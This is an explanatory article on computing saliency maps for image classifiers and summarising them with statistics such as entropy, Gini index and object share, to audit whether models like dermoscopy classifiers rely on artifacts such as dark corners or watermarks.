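# Measuring where image classifiers focus with saliency-map statistics, and detecting reliance on spurious correlations

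## What saliency statistics are for

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. A saliency map is a grid of numbers showing how much each region of an image contributed to one of those scores. People mostly colour the grid, lay it over the image and look at it. Saliency statistics instead reduce each map to one or two numbers. An auditor can collect these numbers for every image in a test set and use them to try to judge whether the classifier relies on the object it should recognise or on something that tends to appear alongside it.

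Skin cancer classifiers show why saliency statistics would be useful. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks to tell melanoma from benign moles in dermoscopic photographs, which doctors take through a lit magnifying lens. The networks had a mean AUC of 85%, meaning that a random melanoma scored higher than a random mole about 85 times in 100. Of two networks that each had an AUC of 85%, one recognised a melanoma with a confidence of 0.999, while the other classified a melanoma as a mole with a confidence of 0.996. The second network's saliency maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, which are not part of the skin and appear because the lens is round and less light reaches the edges of the frame. Young and colleagues found the problem by looking at individual maps, and they warned that this would probably become impractical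 for large test sets.

### Why a good test score can hide the problem

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The last step, called the softmax, takes the exponentials of the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives the probabilities that users see.

A spurious correlation is an association between an image feature and the label that holds in the training data even though the feature is not part of what defines the class. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do appear in front of water) from those that data collection creates (every waterbird photograph has the same photographer's signature). Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, since a habitat classifier would need to use the water. An artifact is a concrete feature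 that carries a spurious correlation, such as a watermark, a ruler, a hospital marker or a dark corner. Ordinary training provides images and labels but doesn't specify which features to use, so a network often learns to rely on the artifact when it is easier to learn, or less noisy, than the features that matter.

Reliance is how much a model's output would change if a given feature were different. A correlation in the data does not guarantee it, because a network may ignore the artifact. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) contains a direct way to measure it. The experimenters added four purple dots, resembling the ink marks that dermatologists make on skin, to synthetic skin images, and computed

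$$\Delta = \overline{\log p(\text{malignant})}_{\text{dots}} - \overline{\log p(\text{malignant})}_{\text{no dots}}$$

A Δ far from zero means that the model relies on the dots.

Test accuracy can miss a classifier's reliance on spurious correlations. Suppose that 95% of the cat photographs in a collection carry a watermark and 95% of the dog photographs do not. A classifier that detects only watermarks will score 95% on every test set with those proportions. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from 2022, describes two cat-and-dog classifiers that perform about equally well on 50 test images in which every cat has a watermark. On a different collection, one of them classifies almost every image as a dog.

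Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, exposed this kind of failure by splitting the test set into one group for each combination of label and spurious feature. They then reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model did worst. For their Waterbirds dataset they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training had an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The average can hide such failures because a model that misclassifies every image in a group making up about 1% of the images loses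 only about one point of average accuracy.

Researchers still report worst-group and average accuracy side by side, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). But measuring worst-group accuracy requires somebody to have thought of the artifact and labeled every test image for it. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) provides such labels for seven artifacts in 20,211 dermoscopy images, using two automated detection systems and two human reviewers who went through 10,711 separate decisions. Dark corners appeared in 32.7% of the images from one public collection (ISIC-2019), 92.0% of another (PH2) and 1.7% of a third (Derm7pt). A correlation involving dark corners could therefore hold throughout one collection but apply to very few images in another, and a test set drawn from the first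 would not reveal the problem. Saliency maps appeal to auditors mainly because they need no artifact labels.

### How a saliency map is made

The simplest method measures how much the logit responds to a tiny change in each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates this with a linear classifier, where the logit is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. Each pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its derivative or, for colour images, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map.

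A derivative can be zero even where the input mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the derivative is zero, although moving *x* from 0 to 2 accounts for the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the derivatives along a straight path from a neutral baseline image *x′* to the real image *x*:

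$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, as it should be. In general, the attributions sum to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. The usual baseline for images is black, which makes the factor in front of the integral zero for any black pixel, so those pixels get exactly zero attribution. Integrated gradients with a black baseline is therefore a very poor tool for detecting reliance on dark corners.

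Grad-CAM does its work deeper in the network. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of small pattern detectors, and each detector in the last such layer outputs a feature map, a coarse grid that records where in the image its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map *A*<sup>k</sup> by the average gradient of the logit *y*<sup>c</sup> over its *Z* cells, add up the weighted maps, and set negative totals to zero (the ReLU operation):

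$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In a network whose last feature maps are 7 by 7, *Z* = 49 and each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of feature maps, but this example has two. The first responds to pigment patterns and has the value 2 in the nine central cells, and the second responds to dark edges and has the value 3 in the four corner cells. All other values are zero. If the averaged gradients for "melanoma" are 0.5 and 0.4, each central cell gets 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and each corner cell gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The map totals 13.8, and the corners account for 4.8 of that, or about 35%.

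If the weight of the second map is instead −0.4, dark corners count as evidence against melanoma. The corner cells come to −1.2, the ReLU sets them to zero, and the melanoma map highlights only the lesion, even though the network depends on the corners exactly as much as before. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to keep only the features that raise the score of the class in question, and localisation got worse without it. The choice of class therefore matters in an audit, because a map for one class can omit an artifact that the model uses heavily.

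Perturbation methods change the image and record how the output changes, without using gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of the input to find which parts of the scene mattered to the classifier. Covering one small patch at a time can miss what the model relies on. With Google PAIR's watermark model, the watermark drops out of the map on a fine grid because hiding one small piece of it leaves enough for the model to detect. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once. They draw random 7 by 7 patterns of on and off cells, enlarge and shift them, multiply the image by each, and average the masks, weighted by the model's resulting scores. A pixel gets a high value if the model's scores tended to be high when that pixel was visible. The method is slow, since they used 4,000 masks for one network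 and 8,000 for another, but it works on any model whose outputs are available.

Kernel SHAP also removes parts of the image in many combinations, then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which parts were present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the regression weights that make the fitted coefficients equal Shapley values. A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is a part's average contribution over all the orders in which the parts can be added. The number of model runs needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of parts, so in practice people use only a sample of the combinations. When Young and colleagues ran each method twice on the same model and image, Grad-CAM gave identical maps, while the two Kernel SHAP maps had a mean structural similarity of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match.

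Transformers, the other main kind of vision network, cut the image into patches and compute attention weights, which set how much information each patch passes to the others. One can plot these weights as a saliency map, but no class score enters their calculation. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, point out that raw attention is not tied to any output class, so the plot is the same whether one wants to explain "malignant" or "benign". A high weight also does not imply an effect on the output, since attention can be redistributed without much change in what the model produces (*Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, 2026).

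In one test, attention identified the image patches a classifier relied on better than random ordering did, but less well than Grad-CAM. Poolpol and colleagues deleted patches from breast MRI scans in order of supposed importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where lower is better. Random order scored 0.512, last-layer attention 0.407 and Grad-CAM 0.336. Averaging Grad-CAM over all the classes, which removes the information about which output to explain, raised its score to 0.475, worse than attention. Their classifier was only 57% accurate and they tested a single task, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers.

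### From a map to a claim about reliance

Statistics on saliency maps measure either how concentrated the saliency is, usually with entropy, or where it falls, most simply as the share that falls on the object. An auditor needs to distinguish the two, because saliency can be just as concentrated on a watermark as on a cat's face.

The auditor hopes to infer what the model relies on. If most of the saliency across a test set lies off the object, the model presumably uses the background, and if most of it lies on the object, the model is presumably sound. These inferences assume that the map ranks regions by their real effect on the output, and that the auditor can tell which feature of a high-saliency region caused that effect.

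Saliency maps sometimes lead to a correct inference about what a classifier relies on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on images from a search engine, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the total per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. But a face is part of the person, so a location statistic that treated the whole person as the object would not have revealed the problem. Google PAIR describe a similar case, in which a classifier relies on the colour of the animal but its maps highlight the face and body, much as a sound model's would.

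Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023), in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, trained a network on skin images without dark corners and tested it on images that had them. When the corners were large, the network classified almost every image as melanoma and got only 1% of the non-melanomas right. It had never seen a dark corner in training, so it cannot have learned a correlation between corners and melanoma, but many melanomas are dark brown or black, which may explain the errors. Pewton and colleagues then measured the brightness of the Grad-CAM maps inside and outside the corner region over entire test sets. For this network the maps were clearly brighter in the corners, so the statistic agreed with the network's behaviour.

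They trained a second network on images with artificial hard-edged corners pasted in. On the large-corner images, the location statistic showed its saliency maps favouring the lesion more strongly than in any other condition they compared. Yet the network classified only 13% of the non-melanomas correctly. When they painted over the corners with colours from the surrounding skin, that figure rose to 62%, while the share of melanomas it identified fell from 96% to 65%. Painting over the corners may also have affected the output in other ways, but shifts this large are hard to explain unless the output still depended heavily on the corners, even though the maps favoured the lesion.

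A map that highlights areas outside the object is also ambiguous. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road. A map that marks the road would be correct for this classifier, but would lose points on a score for overlap with the car. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical evaluation that would separate a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. Researchers therefore have to test the hypothesis that a saliency statistic indicates reliance for a particular attribution method, network and kind of artifact. They can do this, for instance, on models they have deliberately trained on a planted artifact, because they then know beforehand what the statistic should detect.

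## Choosing a saliency method and putting the maps on one scale

Two auditors can get very different saliency statistics from the same classifier and images, because the statistics depend on choices they make before judging any model. They have to decide which output to explain, what to do with negative scores, how fine a grid to use and how to scale the values. They also have to pick a saliency method, and the tests for whether a method works well are only partly reliable.

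### Which output to explain

When a network mistakes a melanoma for a mole, an auditor who wants to explain the error needs the map for "mole", the predicted class, because it shows what supported the decision. The map for "melanoma" shows what supported the answer the network rejected. For comparing two models, the true class is often better, because predicted-class maps explain different outputs wherever the models disagree. Some researchers avoid the choice by keeping only images that the network classifies correctly. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) does this with 256 images from each of eight datasets. In an audit for spurious correlations, keeping only those images would discard the ones on which an artifact misled the network.

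Explaining a single logit has a further problem. If one adds the same function *t*(*x*) to every logit, the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{z_a+t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+t}} = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same function *t* of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of *t*. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that logit gradients can therefore change arbitrarily while the training loss stays the same. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with Grad-CAM maps meant to locate a soccer ball. The alteration made the maps computed from logits wrong but left the maps computed from softmax outputs unchanged. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce so drastic a *t*, but it doesn't determine *t*, so two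 networks with identical predictions can have different single-logit maps.

A difference of two logits avoids this, because *t* drops out of *z*<sub>a</sub> − *z*<sub>b</sub>. The difference is also easy to interpret, because it equals the logarithm of *p*<sub>a</sub>/*p*<sub>b</sub>. In a two-class network, the gradient of the probability *p*<sub>a</sub> is *p*<sub>a</sub>*p*<sub>b</sub> times the gradient of the difference, so Grad-CAM gives the same map for both once the auditor scales each map to sum to one. With more than two classes, the auditor has to choose which class to subtract.

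The difference also recovers evidence that the ReLU in Grad-CAM removes, such as dark corners that count against melanoma. The totals for "melanoma minus mole" are the negatives of those for "mole minus melanoma", so whatever the ReLU removes from one map appears in the other.

### Negative scores and grid size

Entropy and object share both use fractions of a map's total saliency, which makes sense only if no score is negative. Suppose the cells on a lesion have positive scores adding up to 6, and the cells in the dark corners have negative scores adding up to −4. If the auditor sets negative scores to zero, the lesion has 100% of the saliency. With absolute values, it has 60%. Dividing by the signed total of 2 would give 300%, which is meaningless as a share. Setting negatives to zero is right for measuring what raised the classifier's score. Absolute values are better in principle for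 measuring reliance, since a feature that lowers the classifier's score also affects its output.

Taking absolute values can turn noise into saliency. Pixel-level gradient maps often contain neighbouring positive and negative scores, which cancel when the signed map is blurred but add up if absolute values are taken first. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele blurred maps that multiply each pixel's gradient by its value. On VGG11, an older convolutional network, the positive scores then gathered around the object and the negative ones elsewhere. Blurring brought no systematic improvement on ResNet18 or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, which re-centres the values passing between layers. They suggest that batch normalisation effectively randomises the signs. If so, maps made with the same rule for handling signs may not be comparable across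 architectures.

Colour images also need a rule for combining the three channel scores into one score per pixel. If the scores are +1, −1 and 0, their average is 0 and their largest absolute value is 1.

The size of the grid sets the range of the entropy, which for a map scaled to portions *p*<sub>i</sub> is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The maximum entropy is ln 49 = 3.89 for a 7 by 7 map and 10.82 for a map of 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging each of the 49 cells into a block of 32 by 32 equal pixels adds ln 1,024 = 6.93 to the entropy of any map, although it adds no new information. Smooth interpolation, the usual way to enlarge maps for display, adds an amount that varies from map to map. Computing the statistic on the original grid is safer.

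Maps computed at deeper layers of the network usually have lower resolution, and depth strongly affects how well a map locates the class. Rao and colleagues arranged four ImageNet photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid and measured how much of the positive saliency for one class fell in the correct quarter. At the input layer, gradient-based methods placed positive scores outside that quarter nearly as often as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's advantage in such comparisons therefore comes largely from the layer at which people normally apply it.

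Grad-CAM also has a weakness that rescaling cannot fix. In another experiment, Rao and colleagues passed the four photographs through the network separately and gave each its own output, so each output depended on only one photograph. Two photographs in opposite corners were of the same class, and Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could have affected the output being explained. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid, so it cannot distinguish a pattern that matters in one place from the same pattern elsewhere.

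### Offsets and scaling

Multiplying a map by a constant has no effect on its entropy or object share, since the constant disappears when the auditor divides by the sum. Adding a constant can change both enormously. Take a 7 by 7 map with four cells at 1 and the other 45 at 0. Each of the four has a quarter of the saliency, so the entropy is ln 4 = 1.39. Now add 0.5 to every cell. The total becomes 4 × 1.5 + 45 × 0.5 = 28.5, and the entropy is

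$$-4\cdot\frac{1.5}{28.5}\ln\frac{1.5}{28.5} - 45\cdot\frac{0.5}{28.5}\ln\frac{0.5}{28.5} \approx 3.81$$

which is close to the maximum of 3.89. If the object covers exactly those four cells, its share falls from 100% to 21%. The ranking of the cells is the same as before, and a colour overlay that stretches the values to the full range would look identical.

Such overlays use min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range:

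$$M' = \frac{M - \min(M)}{\max(M) - \min(M)}$$

This removes the offset and brings the entropy in the example back to 1.39. But it also lowers the entropy of a map that really is almost flat. Schöttl (2020), in *A light-weight method to foster the (Grad)CAM interpretability and explainability*, warns that the rescaling hides gradual differences and can suggest a distinct decision where there was none. In his example, the network classified a photograph of a dog with a probability of 0.999, and the Grad-CAM values run only from 1.029 to 1.358. If a 49-cell map had four cells at the higher value and the rest at the lower one, its entropy would be 3.888 when scaled to sum to one. After min-max scaling it would be 1.39, the same as for a map with four equal cells and zeros everywhere else.

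An offset across the whole map can be a real property of the model. A feature map that is active everywhere and has a positive weight raises every Grad-CAM cell, as one would expect if the network used overall colour or texture. Scaling the map to sum to one without subtracting anything preserves the offset, so it is the better default. The smallest raw value is also worth recording, because it shows how much of a high entropy comes from the offset.

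The usual tests of saliency maps, which hide or reveal pixels in order of saliency and track the model's output, cannot show whether an offset belongs in a map. In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues prove that four common versions give the same score when a constant offset is added, because they use only the order of the pixels. A map can therefore score very well on them and still have the wrong entropy and object share.

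The encoding of the image can also change a map. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that compute the same function, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients were identical. Their integrated gradients differed when the baseline was zero, which is black in one encoding and white in the other, but agreed when the baseline was a black image in both.

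### The weight-randomisation check

A saliency method is useless for an audit if its maps do not depend on what the network has learned. Some saliency maps look much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no model. This similarity prompted Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, to test whether maps depend on the trained weights. They replace the weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the output back towards the input, and compare the new map with the original after each step.

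Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the network was randomized. Guided Backprop, which passes only positive gradients back through each ReLU, failed because it produced the same maps however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, the product of Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM, also failed this way. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues took absolute values but dropped to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs.

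*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) attributes that mixed result to the analysis. Nearly 80% of a typical image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is black, so with a black baseline most scores are zero in any network. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation, and even two random positive maps correlate above 0.8 when the same half of their cells is zero. Excluding the black pixels lowered the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' maps to about 0.4, roughly the correlation between two maps made by multiplying the same digit by unrelated sets of random numbers.

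The training task can also make a saliency method fail the sanity check. On MNIST the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a method may highlight it for both a random network and a trained one, and for the trained network that is correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks without this overlap, such as pairs of photographs in which only one determines the label. Guided Backprop passed on these tasks because it highlighted the photograph that determined the label when the network was trained, and both photographs when the network was random.

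In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found faults in the scoring. A method whose maps are pure noise scores extremely well, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. A good method may deserve a mediocre score, because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and regions that activate strongly there will probably still dominate the output. When they instead tested methods by replacing the most salient patches of ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, Guided Backprop clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients. They conclude that the check can show whether a map responds to the weights but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

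Whether a method passes the randomisation check depends on the threshold. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) counted any change in the maps as a pass, and all ten of their methods passed, including Guided Backprop. Gevaert and colleagues randomised the whole network and failed every method whose maps before and after had an absolute rank correlation above 0.2. Guided Backprop then failed on all eight datasets, while XRAI, which scores whole image segments, passed on MNIST but failed on others. An auditor should therefore run the check on the network and images being audited, with full randomisation and a threshold chosen beforehand. Because noise also passes the check, a pass is only weak evidence for a method, but a failure is a good reason to drop it, at least until a test on a task with a known answer shows that it works.

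### How far methods and quality metrics disagree

Quality metrics don't identify a single best method either. When Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 metrics, most of them correlated only weakly with one another. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM did well on some metrics, and fine-grained gradient methods did well on others. Most metrics also ranked the methods inconsistently from one image to the next. The better of two methods could also change with the dataset. DeepSHAP, which extends the gradient-based method DeepLIFT and takes more compute, scored better than DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of ImageNet images by most metrics, but worse on most MNIST images by almost all of them.

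Some disagreement between methods disappears once their maps have a similar resolution. In the 2 by 2 grids of Rao and colleagues, the location scores from integrated gradients at the input and from Grad-CAM at the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.34 across images on VGG11. Blurring the integrated gradients raised the correlation to 0.80. This shows only that the two methods agree, and both could still be wrong. For an audit, the most important disagreement is about which of two models looks better, and Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM sometimes rank traffic-sign classifiers differently.

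### What to fix before comparing two models

Both models need the same images, the same explained output (including the class to subtract, if the output is a difference of logits) and the same rules for signs, colour channels and scaling. The auditor should record these along with the layer, the image encoding and any baseline image. For methods that sample at random, such as RISE and Kernel SHAP, the auditor should also record the number of samples and the random seed.

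If one network produces a 7 by 7 map and the other a 14 by 14 map, their entropies are not comparable. Summing the finer map over 2 by 2 blocks reduces it to 7 by 7 and preserves its total, although the layers the maps come from may still represent different things.

Some Grad-CAM maps are zero everywhere after the ReLU, so they can't be normalized by dividing by their sum. The auditor should count these maps for each model, because leaving them out without comment could mean that the two models' averages come from different sets of images. It also helps to repeat the comparison with absolute values instead of only positive ones, and with a second saliency method. If the order of the models changes, the auditor can't conclude from the statistic which model relies more on the object.

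## Measuring how concentrated a map is

When a saliency map sums to one, the value in each cell is that cell's share of the total. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) treats such a map as a distribution of the evidence for a class across an image. The map is concentrated if a few cells hold most of the total. Watermarks, rulers and hospital markers are usually small, so a concentrated map might suggest that a classifier relies on them.

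### Entropy and the effective number of cells

Saliency entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, is zero when one cell holds all the saliency and highest when every cell holds the same amount. It is easier to interpret after conversion into an effective number of cells:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}$$

This is the number of equally salient cells that would give the same entropy. Suppose that a 7 by 7 map has the value 8 in the cell over a dog's nose, 2 in each of the four cells beside it, and 0 in the other 44. The total is 16, so the nose has half of the saliency and each neighbouring cell has an eighth:

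$$H = \tfrac12\ln 2 + 4\cdot\tfrac18\ln 8 = 0.347 + 1.040 = 1.386, \qquad e^{1.386} = 4$$

Five cells are nonzero, but the effective number is 4 because the saliency is divided unequally among them. A completely even map has an effective number of 49.

The conversion also makes differences in entropy easier to interpret. Lowering the entropy by ln 2, about 0.69, always halves the effective number of cells, whether from 49 to 24.5 or from 4 to 2.

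Published entropies come in different units. In *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mention an entropy of 6.0 for a map of 14 by 14 patches. The maximum for 196 patches is ln 196 = 5.28 in natural units, so they must have used base-2 logarithms, which give a maximum of 7.61. Their 6.0 corresponds to 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 effective patches. Schöttl gives an entropy of 0.991 for the almost flat map of a dog. In natural units, the entropy of such a map would be close to the maximum for its grid, so this figure is on another scale. Comparing entropies from two sources requires checking the base of the logarithm and the size of the grid.

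### What the other measures add

Several other measures of concentration are in use. The table gives five of them for six made-up 7 by 7 maps.

| Map | Entropy | Effective cells | Gini index | Dispersion | Ellipsoidal area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal cells in a 2 by 2 block | 1.39 | 4.0 | 0.92 | 11.3 | 0.25 |
| Four equal cells in the corners of the map | 1.39 | 4.0 | 0.92 | 11.3 | 9.00 |
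| One cell at 8, the four beside it at 2 | 1.39 | 4.0 | 0.93 | 14.3 | 0.25 |
| 80% in the central cell, the rest spread evenly | 1.27 | 3.6 | 0.78 | 30.4 | 0.82 |
| Seven equal cells along one edge | 1.95 | 7.0 | 0.86 | 6.0 | 0.00 |
| 49 equal cells | 3.89 | 49.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 4.00 |

The Gini index is best known as a measure of income inequality. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to the absolute values of a map's scores. If *p*<sub>(k)</sub> is the *k*-th smallest share among *n* cells, then

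$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_{(k)}\,\frac{n-k+\frac12}{n}$$

The Gini index is 0 for an even map and 1 − 1/*n* for a map of *n* cells with a single salient cell. A higher Gini index therefore means more concentration, whereas higher entropy means less.

The two measures can rank maps in opposite orders. A map with 80% of its saliency in the central cell is more concentrated than a map split equally among four cells by entropy (1.27 against 1.39), but less concentrated by the Gini index (0.78 against 0.92). The Gini index differs because the remaining 20% covers 48 cells, and its formula gives most weight to the cells with the smallest shares. An auditor should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, or report both. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports both at several grid resolutions for CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and for versions of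 CLIP trained to resist small malicious changes to the image. The trends were consistent, and on coarse grids the standard and robust versions differed by either measure.

Schöttl's dispersion is the variance of the map's values divided by the square of their mean, $\sigma^2/\mu^2$, which equals $n\sum_i p_i^2 - 1$. It uses the same shares as entropy, but squaring them gives the largest cells more influence. Like entropy, it changes if a constant is added to every value, so it stays low for nearly flat maps.

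The ellipsoidal area, also from Schöttl, takes account of how the salient cells lie relative to one another. One treats the shares as weights on the cells' positions and computes the covariance matrix of those positions. If its eigenvalues are λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>, which are the variances along the longest and shortest axes of the salient area, then

$$ca = \sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}$$

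When four equal cells form a block, both variances and the ellipsoidal area are 0.25. If the cells are instead in the corners of the map, both variances are 9, and the area is larger than for a completely even map. The measure can therefore distinguish a compact patch from scattered points with the same entropy. It fails for straight lines, where one variance is zero. If a classifier's saliency lay entirely along a ruler at the edge of a skin photograph, the area would be 0, the same as for a single cell.

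Spatial entropy distinguishes patches from scattered points by comparing neighbouring cells. Muşat and Andonie (2021), in *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning*, used it to study how Grad-CAM maps change from one layer of a network to the next. They convert each map to grey levels from 0 to 255, and for every pair of levels *g* and *g′* they estimate the probability $p_{gg'}(k,l)$ that two pixels *k* rows and *l* columns apart have those levels. From this they compute

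$$H(k,l) = -\sum_{g}\sum_{g'} p_{gg'}(k,l)\,\ln p_{gg'}(k,l), \qquad H_R(k,l) = \frac{H(k,l)-H(0)}{H(0)}$$

where *H*(0) is the entropy of the grey levels taken one pixel at a time. The final score is the average of *H*<sub>R</sub> over the neighbours to the left and right, above and below. In a 7 by 7 map with four white cells on black, *H*(0) is 0.28 wherever the white cells are. The entropy of neighbouring pairs is 0.57 if the four form a block away from the edge and 0.62 if they are isolated from each other, since in a block a cell's neighbour is easier to predict.

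*H*(0) is easy to confuse with saliency entropy. *H*(0) depends on how many different grey levels occur, and it is zero for a completely even map, whose saliency entropy is at its maximum. Readers who see a map described as having "low entropy" need to check which of the two the writer computed.

The measures so far use only the map. Effective complexity, from Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, also requires running the model. One ranks the features, here the cells, by absolute saliency, keeps the top *k* as they are and gives the others random values. The effective complexity is the smallest *k* for which the expected difference from the original output, measured by a loss function ℓ, stays below a chosen tolerance ε:

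$$k^* = \min\{\,k : \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f(x), f(x_{\text{top }k\text{ kept}}))\,] < \varepsilon\,\}$$

Effective complexity can expose a wrong map that entropy misses. If a classifier detects only a watermark that fills one cell in a photo of a dog, a correct map puts all its saliency on that cell and has an entropy of 0 and an effective complexity of 1. A faulty map that puts all its saliency on one cell of the dog also has an entropy of 0, but its effective complexity is higher because keeping only that cell does not preserve the output. The correct map gets the best possible score even though the classifier relies entirely on an artifact. Effective complexity also depends on the tolerance and on how the random values are chosen.

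### Moving the saliency does not change the entropy

Entropy is a sum with one term per cell, so shuffling the cells of a map does not change it. Four equally salient cells give an entropy of 1.39 whether they all lie on a dog, all lie on a watermark, or are split evenly between the two. Shuffling does not change the Gini index or dispersion either. The ellipsoidal area and spatial entropy do change when cells scatter, but moving a whole block from the dog to the watermark leaves the area unchanged, and the spatial entropy too unless the block touches an edge. To tell whether a map is concentrated on the dog or the watermark, an auditor needs a measure of location, such as the object share.

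Researchers originally proposed entropy as a measure of how complex an explanation is, not as a test of the model. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define complexity as the entropy of the explanation's absolute scores after scaling. They prefer low complexity because people cannot process much information at once. They measure faithfulness separately, by replacing random sets of features with neutral values and correlating the change in the model's output with the total score of each set. They note that an explanation with equal scores everywhere would be complex even if it were faithful. A low-entropy map is wrong if the model uses the whole image.

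In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of mathematical definitions, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) also class entropy as a measure of complexity, meaning the effort a person needs to understand an explanation. They doubt whether it always matches what people find complex. They also describe a tension between complexity and faithfulness, as in Guided Backprop, whose maps look cleaner than plain gradients but represent the model less faithfully. Choosing a saliency method for its low entropy could therefore make an audit worse. Averaging maps from different methods can also raise entropy. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations of a two-feature input, one with all its weight on the first feature and the other with all its weight on the second. Each has an entropy of 0, but their average has the maximum entropy, ln 2.

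A map can have low entropy because it is concentrated on an artifact, as happened in a chest X-ray experiment. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 attention heads of a transformer, each of which computes its own set of attention weights. Three heads had an entropy below 3.0 over the 196 image patches. One of them, with an entropy of 2.88, concentrated on text stamped in the corner of the X-ray. On 123 of 200 images, its average attention per patch was more than twice as high in the top-left corner as in the centre.

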